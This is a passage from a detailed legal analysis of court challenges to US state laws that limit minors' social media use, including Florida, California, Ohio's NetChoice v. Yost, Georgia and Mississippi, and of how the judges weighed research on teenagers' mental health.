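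On October 14, 2026, a panel of the same court unanimously threw out Walker's injunction. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that HB 3 applies to platforms "wholly without regard to the topics discussed" on them, and that Truth Social was as likely to be covered as Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). The panel expected the law to survive because it "doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary," according to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026).

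The panel described the state's interest as "protecting minors from social media addiction." That is narrower than Utah's and Nebraska's claims about depression, self-harm and eating disorders, and it suits Florida's definition because compulsive use is at least reflected in hours of use. The panel also noted that HB 3 covers platforms "that have been determined to induce heavy use by children." The word "induce" implies that the site causes the heavy use, but the law's threshold, a count of hours, can show only that many children use the site heavily. Heavy use also isn't the same as addiction. Orben and Przybylski's objections to the research on depression don't apply to Florida's interest as the panel stated it, but Florida would still need evidence about compulsion if a court asked for it.

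The October ruling, like Walker's, is a prediction, and the lawsuit now returns to Tallahassee. A separate case may produce better evidence. Florida sued Snap in April 2025 for allegedly breaking HB 3, and that August a federal judge refused to order the company to comply. The Eleventh Circuit vacated that decision too, on the same day it ruled for Florida, and sent the case to state court. To win there, Florida should have to prove that Snapchat meets the law's definition, including the threshold for use.

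Newsom ruled for Georgia a day later, but for a different reason. As Reason reported, NetChoice hadn't even given the court a full list of the members that Georgia's law covered, so it hadn't made the comparison that a facial challenge requires.

### California: keep the account, change the feed

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) lets minors keep their accounts, but a site needs a parent's consent to show them an "addictive feed," which the act defines as posts by other users that the site selects using information about the person or the device. Sites also need consent to send minors notifications from midnight to 6 a.m. and during school hours. By default, sites must hide the number of likes on posts in a minor's feed and show the minor's own posts only to people connected to the account.

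A 14-year-old could still ask for posts about volleyball and get them, because the act exempts feeds that show a category the user explicitly requested. But the site couldn't send her ten more videos about dieting because she paused on one. The act addresses worries about addictive design much more closely than Florida's ban does, since she loses only the recommendations based on what the site infers about her.

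The evidence cited in the act is of the usual kind. Legislators cited surveys finding that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and more than a third say they use it "almost constantly." Those figures don't measure the effects of use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), legislators also pointed to mounting evidence linking minors' use to eating disorders, disrupted sleep, depression and self-harm.

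Judge Edward Davila issued that order on December 31, 2024, the day before the act was due to take effect. He blocked the limits on notifications and the requirement to publish yearly figures on young users, and California did not appeal either point. He did not block the feed rules. He doubted that an algorithm that responds only to users' behavior is expressive, and NetChoice had not given him enough information about all the feeds the act might cover. NetChoice also challenged the feed rules as they applied to particular members, but Davila wanted those companies to join the case themselves so the court could learn how each one's feed works.

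The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put the whole act on hold while it considered NetChoice's appeal. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia filed a brief, including Texas, Utah, New York and Massachusetts. On September 9, 2025, the panel upheld nearly all of Davila's decision. Nelson (2025), in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, agreed that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts, and that NetChoice had not supplied enough of them.

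The one point on which NetChoice won best illustrates how the level of scrutiny affects the outcome. Nelson considered two default settings from the same act, both meant to protect children. He found the rule on like counts content-based, applied strict scrutiny, and held that hiding the counts was not the least restrictive way to protect minors' mental health. He found the private-account rule content-neutral, and it survived intermediate scrutiny.

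The like-count rule might have done better if judges had simply followed the research. Braghieri and colleagues concluded that Facebook hurt students largely by inviting unfavorable comparisons with others, and like counts let users make such comparisons in numbers. Their study is only indirect support for the rule because it didn't test whether hiding the counts helps. Private accounts may help protect users from strangers, but their connection with depression is even looser. The like-count rule failed because it singled out one kind of information, and no study of teenagers could change that.

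SB 976 also requires sites to work out which users are adults, starting on January 1, 2027. Both courts declined to decide whether that duty is constitutional because California had not yet written the regulations. Davila thought the burden might depend on the method, since software that estimates age in the background might deter fewer adults than a demand for a driver's license.

### The design code's duty to assess risks

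California had tried a broader approach two years earlier with its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. NetChoice sued in December 2022, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the act in September 2023. She assumed that its rules concerned commercial speech, which gets a form of intermediate scrutiny, but still ruled against the state.

To defend the risk assessments, the state relied on its pediatric expert, Jenny Radesky, for evidence that some product designs harm children. Freeman did not need to dispute this evidence, because she read the act as asking companies to assess the risks of how they handle children's data, not the risks of the designs Radesky criticized. So the state had not shown that the assessments would reduce the harm Radesky described.

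In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the assessments were probably unconstitutional, but for another reason. The act required companies to give an opinion on whether children might come across harmful material on their sites, and then to plan how to reduce the risk. The panel saw this as compelled speech and as a way of getting companies to censor for the state, and it applied strict scrutiny. It said California could instead have offered companies incentives to provide voluntary filters, educated parents and children, or enforced existing criminal laws. It also suggested that California could have required companies to disclose information about their data practices and product design without having to address exposure to harmful content.

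That suggestion is useful to legislators because it separates two questions that the act combined. One is about the product, such as whether autoplay keeps 12-year-olds on the site after midnight, and a company can answer it from its own data. The other is whether a 12-year-old could see something harmful, which a company can answer only by judging other people's speech. Better research on adolescent mental health would not have fixed that defect.

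The panel lifted the injunction against the other parts of the act because neither the parties nor Freeman had examined everything those parts covered. In March 2025, after further argument, Freeman blocked the entire act again. This time she found it content-based, partly because a company could not tell whether the act applied without considering whether its material would appeal to children. California appealed again.

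### Arkansas: leaving causation for later

Arkansas's Act 901 of 2025 penalized companies for using any design, algorithm or feature that they knew, or should have known, would cause a user to develop an eating disorder, become addicted to the site or attempt suicide. It did not list specific features. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025.

Act 901 would have penalized a company only after someone had shown that a feature caused an injury, which is more proof than any other law seems to demand. But a company has to choose its features before anyone is hurt. It would have to decide today whether its feed causes eating disorders, a question on which Haidt and Odgers still disagree, and a court would judge later whether it should have known. The act would have shifted much of the risk of scientific uncertainty, which *Brown* places on the state, to companies. A cautious company might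 respond by hiding anything about food or suicide from everyone, including posts by people describing how they recovered.

Juries do decide such questions in the injury trials, as one did for K.G.M., but only after hearing months of expert evidence about one person's life. Act 901 required companies to make the same judgment about every user in advance.

### A looser fit, or less proof?

A trial over a design law, with a full record, might show clearly whether a state needs less proof under *Turner* than under *Brown*. Judge Shelby demanded causal evidence from Utah under strict scrutiny, but he might have accepted less under *Turner*'s easier test.

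The California and Florida rulings differ mainly over the fit between a law and its goal. Walker assumed that Florida's interest was significant but found the law too blunt, while the Eleventh Circuit accepted an important interest and found the law narrow enough. In California, the rule on like counts failed strict scrutiny because it wasn't the least restrictive way to protect minors' mental health, a requirement the private-account rule didn't have to meet. Intermediate scrutiny gave the states more choice of remedy than strict scrutiny, but none of these outcomes depended on a finding that social media does or doesn't cause depression.

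A state gains far more if the feature it regulates isn't speech. Davila explained that a state has to justify a restriction only after the challenger makes a plausible claim that the law restricts its speech. California kept its rules on personalized feeds because NetChoice hadn't shown enough about how those feeds work, so the state never had to prove that they harm anyone. Companies that want to make California prove harm will have to show the court how their algorithms work.

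## How did three appeals judges read the same Ohio evidence?

The three judges reached different conclusions in *NetChoice v. Yost*, decided on June 18, 2026. Judge Eric Clay held that Ohio's evidence was strong enough to justify its parental consent law even under strict scrutiny. Judge Alice Batchelder discussed the research in more detail than Clay did but ruled for Ohio without deciding whether the evidence was sufficient. Judge Kevin Ritz agreed that social media harms minors but would have struck the law down. Ohio won 2–1, but no majority held that its evidence was sufficient.

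The trial judge and three appeals judges read the same papers but disagreed about what the papers proved and how much proof the law required.

### What the two sides filed

Under Ohio's law, the parent of a child under 16 can consent to an account by signing a form, using a credit card or calling a toll-free number, among other methods, and can later withdraw consent. To decide whether children are likely to use a site, officials and courts may consider eleven factors, including its subject matter, its music and whether it features celebrities who appeal to children. The law exempts sites where users only review products or comment on stories from "established and widely recognized" news outlets.

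According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, NetChoice and Ohio agreed to forgo discovery and expert testimony and to treat the evidence from their preliminary-injunction briefs as admissible. NetChoice had already won an injunction on that evidence, so it had little reason to want more. Both sides added some material when they asked for summary judgment.

Ohio's most important exhibit was the Surgeon General's advisory. Another was a 2023 study in which Raffoul and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that six large platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to Americans under 18 in 2022, including more than $2 billion from children under 13. The estimate is evidence that the platforms had a motive to keep children online, but the researchers did not measure how social media affects those children.

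Ohio also filed a journal article that, from Batchelder's description, appears to be Orben's study of the ages at which adolescents are most sensitive to social media. The researchers wrote that there was "still considerable uncertainty" about how social media relates to well-being and that earlier reviews had found "small or negligible" negative links. Ohio may have filed the article for its findings on young teenagers, but it also gave NetChoice one of its best arguments.

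Some of Ohio's evidence concerned harms other than depression. An investigator of child exploitation described in an affidavit how anonymity and encrypted private messages help predators groom children. Ohio also submitted the companies' terms of service. Facebook's terms give the company a broad license to use whatever a user posts, and require users to bring lawsuits in California. Ohio argued that such contracts exploit children and make it harder for them to get a remedy for other harms.

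NetChoice relied on declarations from its general counsel, a co-owner of Dreamwidth, and a witness for Goodreads, a site where readers discuss books. It answered the research mainly by pointing to the limits that Murthy's office had acknowledged in the advisory.

### The trial ruling

In April 2025 Judge Algenon Marbley, of the federal trial court in Columbus, ruled for NetChoice and barred Ohio from enforcing the law. He thought social media use did minors some harm, but agreed with NetChoice that the state's research was "based on correlation." He also called the law a "breathtakingly blunt instrument" for reducing the harm. He reasoned that if parents worry about the adult section of a library, the state can't respond by requiring children to bring a permission slip to enter the building.

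Marbley therefore found that Ohio's proof was insufficient and that the law was not properly tailored. He also held that the law was too vague and that NetChoice could assert the rights of minors who use its members' sites.

Before that ruling, but a week after the two sides finished their summary-judgment briefs, the Supreme Court decided *Moody* and explained how much a challenger must show about everything a law covers. Marbley asked whether he should reopen discovery. NetChoice said the record was sufficient. Ohio said it was not, but that NetChoice had the burden of proof. Marbley sided with NetChoice because he thought the law raised the same free-speech problem at every site it covered.

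### Judge Clay: enough evidence under the hardest test

Clay applied strict scrutiny because he found the law content-based, since its factors direct officials to consider a site's subject matter and its exemption favors news. He accepted that protecting children is a compelling interest and turned to *Brown*, the case on violent video games, for the rest of the analysis.

Clay thought Ohio's law was a different kind of regulation from California's, which had kept minors from buying particular content. Ohio's law does not tell companies which ideas they may show a child, and in his view it addresses the "objective effects" of using social media, a phrase he took from *Brown*. As Ritz pointed out, this is hard to reconcile with Clay's own finding that the law favors news over other subjects.

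Clay also thought Ohio's studies were better than California's. Ohio relied on the Surgeon General and on researchers who had found "a potentially significant connection" between social media and serious harms such as depression. Finally, the games in *Brown* had seemed no worse than other violent media, but Clay wrote that NetChoice had given him no evidence that other media harm minors in the same way as social media.

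He concluded that the link between social media and minors' well-being was "neither novel nor implausible," and that Ohio had therefore presented enough evidence.

Clay acknowledged that much of the research establishes only correlation. He added that "some experiments" suggest social media drives psychological harm to minors, but his source was an article in the American Psychological Association's magazine, and he gave no exhibit number for it. He cited the study of advertising revenue for some of the health effects. He did not mention the two Facebook studies of adults, which were the advisory's best causal evidence and would have supported him better than the sources he chose.

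On tailoring, NetChoice argued that Ohio could instead tell parents about existing controls. Clay gave Ohio's answer, a good one, that parents can't use a platform's controls if they don't know their child has joined it. Under a consent rule, they find out beforehand. NetChoice also objected that a site Ohio considers dangerous doesn't become safe because a parent approves it. Clay replied that the danger lies in unsupervised use, so parents' involvement "will inherently mitigate" some of the harm. He cited no evidence for that. As the judges described them, Ohio's exhibits concern the harm and the companies' motives, and none tested whether a consent rule helps.

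Clay was less convincing about sites that lack the features Ohio blames for harming minors. He wrote that NetChoice had not clarified which of its members run such sites, but six pages earlier he had quoted Dreamwidth's co-owner, who said the site doesn't use an algorithm to sort posts by predicted interest. He also wondered whether a site without those features has any protected speech at stake. That doubt makes sense only if the court ignores the people who write on Dreamwidth. Clay had already held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of minors, because its members profit from the habits that Ohio considers harmful.

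Clay also adopted Ohio's reading of the law as a rule about contracts. On that reading, a company can avoid penalties by no longer requiring a contract, so a site could drop its terms of service and show a 12-year-old the same endless feed without telling her parents. That would protect her from a bad contract but not from depression, the harm Clay's comparison with *Brown* depends on.

### Judge Batchelder: a careful review that decided nothing

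Batchelder described the research more fully and fairly than Clay did. She cited the trial that paid adults to leave Facebook and, "[p]erhaps most strikingly," research on Facebook's staggered arrival at colleges. She also quoted the advisory's statement that most of the research was correlational, and the passage on uncertainty from Ohio's own journal article. She noted that some older teenagers might do better with limited, supervised use than with none, and that harm might appear only above some threshold. If so, a consent rule could leave a 15-year-old worse off when her parents never answer the request, but Batchelder did not discuss that possibility.

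She then gave two reasons why NetChoice's complaint about correlation was weaker than it seemed. She wrote that researchers have struggled to study the question because the companies hold the data, and that some companies make their sites addictive on purpose. She quoted a former Facebook executive who told Congress in 2020 that the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook," and noted that NetChoice had not countered the allegation.

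The companies' control of the data is a good reason not to treat weak evidence of harm as proof of safety, but nobody can infer what the missing data would have shown. Ohio had also agreed to forgo discovery, its best chance of getting such data from NetChoice's members. The executive's testimony is evidence of what Facebook intended, but it doesn't establish how many children became addicted. He was speaking about users in general, at a hearing on extremism.

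Batchelder concluded that the correlation was "significant enough to garner the attention of researchers," the Surgeon General and many state legislatures. She did not reach the question of whether it was significant enough to justify a restriction on speech. She doubted that strict scrutiny applied but did not decide the issue.

Batchelder ruled for Ohio because NetChoice had challenged the whole law without showing everything the law does. A site may run a curated feed, which is probably the company's own speech, and also carry private messages, which may not be. Batchelder thought she couldn't weigh one against the other on this record. She blamed NetChoice for the missing evidence because it had told Marbley, after *Moody*, that it needed nothing more. Ritz called the same materials "voluminous," and Clay thought a fuller record would serve no purpose.

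She agreed with Clay that NetChoice could not assert minors' rights. This mattered to her reasoning because, when a court considers only the companies' rights, the result may depend on what each service does. If minors' rights counted too, every application of the law would look much the same, since each one keeps some children from speaking on a site.

### Judge Ritz: too weak and too broad

Ritz did not dispute Ohio's view of the danger to minors, and he quoted Judge Brooks's finding of harm in the Arkansas case. But he thought Ohio's law was a poor way to address that danger.

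If a father approves his 14-year-old daughter's account, she may then scroll until 3 a.m. every night, and the law never requires anyone to ask him again. Ritz could not see how this approval would protect her sleep or her mood. The consent requirement helps only if the father refuses, so the law is too weak for children whose parents agree. It is also too broad, because a refusal blocks every harmless use of the site as well.

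Ritz slightly understated what the law offers parents. The father would receive a list of the site's moderation features and could withdraw his consent if he saw his daughter deteriorating. But the law doesn't require the site to tell him how long she spends online, or require him to look at the list, so Clay's confidence that the father would stay involved still rests on a guess.

Ritz also asked how a company would know that the adult calling its toll-free number is the child's parent. He rejected Ohio's argument about contracts because the state could have banned the particular terms it objected to.

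He did not need to decide whether Ohio's studies were better than California's because, he wrote, the Supreme Court had assumed in *Brown* that violent games were a serious social problem and had still rejected parental consent as the solution. He would have upheld Marbley's ruling for NetChoice but limited the injunction to NetChoice, its members and their users.

### Counting the votes

| Question | Marbley (trial court) | Clay | Batchelder | Ritz |
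|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the judge make of the evidence of harm? | Use has a cost, but the research is correlational | Sufficient | A significant correlation; sufficiency not decided | Accepted the harm; did not rule on the studies |
| Does strict scrutiny apply? | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, not decided | Yes |
| May NetChoice assert minors' rights? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Could the court decide the free-speech claim on this record? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
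| Does the law survive? | No | Yes | Not decided | No |
| Ruled for | NetChoice | Ohio | Ohio | NetChoice |

Two of the three appeals judges thought that strict scrutiny applied and that the record was complete enough to decide the free-speech claim, but they disagreed about whether the law was valid. NetChoice lost because Batchelder, who thought its challenge was incomplete, voted with Clay, who thought the law was valid.

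In its *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2026), NetChoice argued that the panel had produced "no controlling opinion." That is right about the evidence, since a state can cite Clay's view that the research satisfies strict scrutiny only as the view of one judge. But Clay and Batchelder agreed about minors' rights, and that part of the ruling is the most likely to bind trial courts in the states the Sixth Circuit covers, which are Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee.

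### Does "neither novel nor implausible" fit strict scrutiny?

Clay took that standard from an earlier decision of his own court. That decision repeats the sliding scale from *Shrink Missouri*, in which the Supreme Court applied a test less demanding than strict scrutiny.

Under the sliding scale Clay used, California should have needed little evidence in *Brown*, because the idea that violent games make children aggressive was neither new nor far-fetched in 2011. Parents had worried about violent entertainment for generations, and many psychologists thought their studies supported the worry. But California lost, and the Court said that ambiguous proof was not enough. *Brown* is the later case and applied the same strict scrutiny that Clay was applying, so it is hard to see how the sliding scale could excuse Ohio from what California had to show.

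Clay could reply that strict scrutiny doesn't always require studies. He cited *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), where the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny but upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. Florida wanted to protect public confidence in judges, and the Court accepted that such an interest is hard to prove with a documentary record. But researchers can measure depression, and hundreds of studies have done so with conflicting results. A judge can reasonably rely on common sense when nobody can study a question, but it is a much weaker guide when many people have studied the question and disagree.

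The standard also depends on which claim has to be plausible. Clay applied it to a "link" between social media and well-being. Hardly anyone disputes that link, but researchers disagree about whether social media affects well-being. Clay found the link plausible and treated that as enough evidence of causation.

His direct comparison with *Brown* is easier to defend because he addresses the quality of the evidence. Depression is far more serious than a few minutes of noisy play, and a study that follows thousands of adolescents over time is better evidence than the research California offered. A judge could accept all of that and still hold that Ohio had not shown enough.

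### Should NetChoice have had to answer the studies?

Under strict scrutiny the state has to justify its law, so NetChoice did not have to prove that social media is safe. Yet Clay counted it against NetChoice that the group had offered no evidence about the effects of other media. In *Brown*, the challengers did not need to supply that comparison themselves, because a psychologist whose research California relied on had testified in another case that violent games and violent television had effects of about the same size.

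Leaving evidence uncontested still weakens NetChoice's position. If Ohio files a survey in which teenagers who use social media heavily are twice as likely to be depressed, and NetChoice doesn't contest it, a judge can accept that result. But the judge can't conclude from the survey that social media made those teenagers depressed, because it found only a correlation.

NetChoice could easily have filed the National Academies committee's more skeptical report, which came out the month before NetChoice sued. None of the three appeals judges mentioned the report. If NetChoice had filed it, Clay would have had to explain why he preferred Murthy's reading of much of the same research.

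Clay also wrote that any attack on Ohio's studies would at most create a dispute about the facts, which weighs against summary judgment. That is a good reason to undo NetChoice's win, but it doesn't explain why Ohio should win. When the Supreme Court found such a dispute in the first *Turner* decision, it sent the case back for more evidence. Clay and Batchelder instead told the trial court to enter judgment for Ohio.

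Both sides had asked for a final ruling on these papers, and NetChoice had turned down the chance to add to them. But Ohio hadn't asked for more evidence either, although it told Marbley the record was insufficient. Under strict scrutiny, a state that leaves its own evidence incomplete would normally bear the consequences.

### The critics

The law professor Clay Calvert, who is not related to the judge, objected most to the judge's handling of the research. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026), he called it "exceedingly deferential" to Ohio and faulted the judge for not applying *Brown*'s requirement of a direct causal link. But the Court used that phrase in *Brown* to report a concession by California, so the judge did not ignore a settled test. Calvert's point about the word "potentially" in the judge's "potentially significant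 connection" is stronger, because a connection that might turn out to be significant is close to the ambiguous proof that the Court rejected.

Calvert also quoted Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who called the first pages of the decision "cherry-picked, out-of-context horror stories." Masnick has a point about the selection, since Judge Clay's background section cites a Vice article on how social media is "built for addiction" and a remark by Facebook's founding president about what the site might be doing to children's brains. But Masnick was wrong that the judge never mentioned the other side. Clay acknowledged the correlation problem and the benefits for some children, though only in a sentence each.

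Reason's *6th Circuit backs ban on Ohio minors using social media without parental permission* (2026) criticized the court for calling the law a "marginal burden," but only Judge Clay used that phrase. Reason also wrote that the law would require age checks for everyone, but Ohio's lawyer told the trial court that companies could take a child's word about their age. The companies may not want to rely on the lawyer's assurance when fines reach $10,000 a day.

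Whether the burden is marginal depends on the family. For a child with a willing parent, the burden is a form and a few minutes' delay. If the parent refuses or never gets around to it, the child loses access to the site. NetChoice also told the court that several of its members had blocked some or all users in states where similar laws took effect. If companies do the same in Ohio, even a child with a willing parent could lose access.

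### Toward the Supreme Court

ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* (2026) reported the law's return on the day of the ruling. Ohio still couldn't enforce the law, because an appeals court's ruling takes effect only when the court issues its mandate, the formal order that returns the case to the trial court.

In July, NetChoice called the Sixth Circuit's decision "egregiously wrong" and asked the court to reconsider it (MediaPost, *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law*, 2026). The court refused on August 5 (MediaPost, *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law*, 2026). Six days later, NetChoice moved to delay the mandate while it petitioned the Supreme Court.

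To get that delay, NetChoice had to show that its petition would raise a substantial question and that there was good cause to wait. It argued that Clay and Batchelder had created a conflict with the Fifth Circuit, which let NetChoice assert minors' rights in the Mississippi case. The Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such conflicts. NetChoice added that the challengers in *Brown* were also trade associations, and that the Court had still focused most of its analysis on minors' rights. It also compared Ohio's law to a rule requiring parental consent for a library card, and argued that nobody challenging that rule would have to produce evidence about every book on the shelves.

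NetChoice argued in the motion that the law covers sites like Dreamwidth and Goodreads, which nobody claims are harmful. It did not argue that Ohio's studies fail to show causation. That choice was probably wise, since a justice can accept every study in the record and still agree with NetChoice. The Supreme Court could therefore take the case and rule for either side without deciding how much evidence *Brown* requires.

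On August 17 the Sixth Circuit (2026) granted the delay in a one-sentence order, without giving reasons. NetChoice called this a victory for the status quo. The order lasts until the Supreme Court disposes of the case, but lapses if NetChoice doesn't file its petition within ninety days of the Sixth Circuit's final judgment. That period ended on November 3 if counted from the refusal to reconsider, though a justice can extend it. In late October NetChoice previewed its petition in another filing, objecting that the law restricts access to "massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech," according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

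## When do courts rule without weighing the evidence of harm?

A court may never weigh the research on teenagers' mental health, because NetChoice must first meet several other requirements. It can lose for failing to show everything a law covers, or for failing to show that the law would cause enough harm to justify an injunction while the case continues. A court may also refuse to let NetChoice argue on behalf of minors, which removes one of its best claims. A law takes effect on schedule unless a judge blocks it, so a state that wins on these grounds can often enforce its law without proving that social media hurts anyone.

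### Georgia and the missing list

The rule that decided Georgia's appeal comes from *Moody*, the 2024 case on content moderation. The two sides had argued mainly about feeds like Facebook's. The Supreme Court noted that the laws might also cover private messages, email filters and payment apps, where a company may not be expressing anything. It sent both cases back with instructions for judging a facial challenge. A court must identify everything the law applies to, decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment, and compare them with the ones that don't.

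Georgia's SB 351, which Governor Brian Kemp signed in April 2024, requires a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens a social media account. Companies must make "commercially reasonable" efforts to check ages, and they may not use a minor's personal information, other than age and location, to choose ads. NetChoice sued on May 1, 2025, two months before the law was to take effect. Georgia complained that the group had waited a year and then claimed an emergency. NetChoice said it had hoped the legislature would amend or repeal the law.

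In *NetChoice v. Carr*, Judge Amy Totenberg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia blocked the state's social media rules on June 26. She quoted the state's psychiatrist, Kristopher Kaliebe, who wrote that the link between social media and poor mental health "appears to be causal." She did not test that opinion because she thought the law would fail over its 22 exemptions, however serious the harm was. A 14-year-old would need a parent's consent to use YouTube but not Gmail, though Google owns both, and the law left out gaming sites.

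Totenberg dealt with *Moody* briefly. She agreed with NetChoice that the law raises the same First Amendment problem at every site it covers. On that view, the law has no lawful applications to weigh against the unlawful ones, and a judge doesn't need to study each platform.

But the same question can have different answers for different sites. According to the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026), NetChoice itself argued in Tennessee that studies of harm count only against the sites the researchers examined. If that is right, a state might justify a consent rule for Instagram but not for Nextdoor. Under *Moody*, courts must weigh that kind of difference.

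The Eleventh Circuit reversed Totenberg's decision on October 15, 2026. In the extracts that Reason published, Judge Newsom wrote that NetChoice "hasn't provided even a full list of its own members" that the law covers. NetChoice had named eight companies as examples, from Dreamwidth to YouTube, and mentioned "new members" such as Tumblr. It said the law also covered other sites, but named none that carry speech the First Amendment doesn't protect. Newsom added that his court had learned this lesson "the hard way" in *Moody*, where the Supreme Court largely agreed with it about free speech but set aside its ruling because it had considered only the most obvious applications of the law in that case.

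The panel rejected NetChoice's other claims on grounds that also had little to do with children's health. Totenberg had found the phrase "commercially reasonable" too vague, but she had raised that issue herself, and a judge can't grant relief on a claim the challenger never made. The panel also held that Section 230 does not block the advertising rule, because the rule governs what companies do with personal data, not what users post.

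Georgia had argued at length about harm. Its brief, as quoted by Courthouse News, accused companies of knowing about the dangers and, in some instances, "suppressing that information." The panel could rule for the state without deciding whether the accusation was true.

### What would a sufficient record contain?

A challenger to SB 351 would have to apply the law's definition and each of its exemptions to NetChoice's members and other well-known sites. It would have to describe what people can do and find on each covered site, including private messages and any sexual material. It would then have to analyze each of the law's rules separately, since the limit on targeted ads could be valid everywhere even if the consent rule is not.

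Newsom asked for "either hard facts or, at the very least, sufficient briefing," so a careful legal argument about named sites might be enough without internal figures, which NetChoice can't get from companies outside its membership.

The comparison involves more than counting sites. In December 2025, in a case about Georgia's ban on giving gifts such as food and water to voters waiting in line, the Eleventh Circuit (2025) faulted the trial judge for not doing the analysis that *Moody* requires. It said courts should give more weight to the main things a law regulates, but can't ignore the others. The challenger wins only if the unconstitutional applications "substantially outweigh" the constitutional ones.

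Suppose a consent law covers 20 sites. Three carry mostly sexual material that a state may keep from minors, eight are large platforms with personalized feeds, and nine are small discussion forums. If the state can't justify the consent rule for the platforms or the forums, the law is invalid for 17 sites and valid for three, so the facial challenge should succeed.

Now suppose the state proves that the eight large platforms harm children and that asking parents helps. The law is then valid at 11 sites and invalid at nine, and the large platforms carry more weight because they are the law's main target. The facial challenge fails, and the forums have to bring their own challenges.

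In a full *Moody* analysis, a judge may need evidence of harm to decide which applications of a law are lawful. The Georgia appeal ended before that step because the court did not have a complete set of applications.

A challenger might be able to fix part of this failure with a one-page list of covered members, though naming a member can be risky, as Florida's suit against Snap suggests. The challenger also has to find the law's most defensible uses and describe them to the judge, which is awkward for a party trying to overturn the law.

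### Who may speak for a teenager?

Before NetChoice can argue that a law violates minors' rights, it must show that it can sue on behalf of its members, and then that those members can assert the rights of their users. Georgia's lawyers called this arrangement "Rube-Goldberg-esque."

NetChoice usually completes the first step easily, because a company that must comply with a law or pay a fine is itself injured. The second step is harder because people can normally assert only their own rights, but courts make exceptions. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law that barred men under 21 from buying low-alcohol beer, which women could buy at 18. The law put a duty on the seller, and obeying it would have meant denying young men equal treatment.

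Totenberg, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, thought social media companies were in the seller's position. Georgia relied instead on a 2023 case in which the Eleventh Circuit did not let a hotel assert its guests' rights. The hotel had to put up signs calling it a "chronic nuisance," and it argued that this discouraged guests from calling 911. Totenberg answered that the hotel's injury had not caused the guests' injury, whereas a company that obeyed SB 351 would itself turn children away.

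Judges have drawn opposite conclusions from the companies' profits. In Ohio, Judge Marbley thought the profits gave companies a strong incentive to defend minors' access. On appeal, Judge Clay found what the law blog internetcases summarized as a "genuine tension" between the companies' interest in minors' engagement and those minors' welfare.

Clay was right that the conflict exists, since a company whose feed keeps a 13-year-old awake is poorly suited to represent her. But the Supreme Court let the beer seller sue despite a similar conflict. She earned money from drinking that Oklahoma considered dangerous, and the state defended its law as a way to reduce drunk driving.

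A company's interests can also conflict with a teenager's welfare without conflicting with her rights. A 15-year-old who wants an account and a company that wants to give her one want the same ruling. But the companies are much worse representatives of teenagers who would like help spending less time online, and those teenagers may have nobody else in court to represent them.

Minors could sue for themselves, but users have also had trouble establishing standing. The Utah residents and the Texas students both lost partly because the laws they challenged regulate companies, not users. If a court applied both that reasoning and Clay's to the same law, neither the companies nor the minors could bring the minors' claim.

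A minor should be able to show a clearer injury from a parental consent law than from Texas's filtering rule, because she can point to the account she was refused. But she would normally need an adult to sue on her behalf, and a parent who refused consent is unlikely to do so. A parent who would have consented, but objects to the state requiring it, might be a better candidate to bring the suit.

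If a court rules that NetChoice can't assert minors' rights, the case can continue because NetChoice's members can still claim that a law restricts their own speech. But the comparison under *Moody* is then harder to avoid, as Judge Batchelder found in the Ohio case.

### Mississippi: probably unconstitutional, but in force

Mississippi's House Bill 1126 requires companies to check users' ages, get parental consent for minors, and try to protect them from harmful material. Legislators passed it in 2024 after a teenager who had been sexually blackmailed on Instagram died by suicide. The penalties include fines of up to $10,000 per violation and criminal charges.

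Judge Halil Suleyman Ozerden first blocked Mississippi's law in July 2024. The Fifth Circuit sent the case back in April 2025 because he had not made the comparison that *Moody* requires. In June he issued a new injunction that protected only eight platforms run by NetChoice's members. He accepted that the state may have a compelling interest in protecting minors online, but thought it had less restrictive ways to do so, since parents already had many tools to control their children's access.

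The new injunction lasted a month before the Fifth Circuit suspended it on July 17 in a brief order, as Howe reported in *Supreme Court allows restrictions on children’s access to social media to remain in place*. NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to step in, arguing that Mississippi should not be able to "transform the internet before even one judge has explained" why the law was constitutional.

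Attorney General Lynn Fitch replied that the law had applied to other social media sites for more than a year, and that NetChoice had not identified anyone with a complaint about access or any site that had shut down. This is useful evidence about the burden of complying, but weaker evidence about the burden on minors, because minors who can't open accounts are unlikely to report it to a trade association.

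On August 14, 2025, the Supreme Court left the stay in place without giving reasons. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was "likely unconstitutional" but that NetChoice had not adequately shown that the harm to its members outweighed the benefits to the state.

Kavanaugh's conclusion is surprising because courts usually treat any loss of free speech as irreparable. But an irreparable injury can still be small, and he was weighing the harm to some very large companies. Courts also commonly treat blocking an enacted law as an injury to the state in itself, so Mississippi didn't need to show that House Bill 1126 had protected any children. The other justices may have agreed with Kavanaugh or thought the law was valid. A stay can last many months, and in the meantime Mississippi could enforce a law that both Ozerden and Kavanaugh considered probably unconstitutional.

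### Tennessee: nearly twenty months without an answer

Tennessee's Protecting Children from Social Media Act requires companies to check the age of everyone who opens a new account, get a parent's consent for anyone under 18, and give parents a way to set daily time limits. NetChoice sued in October 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction, but the law took effect on January 1, 2025, before the court ruled on the request. The judge then withdrew from the case, and another took over.

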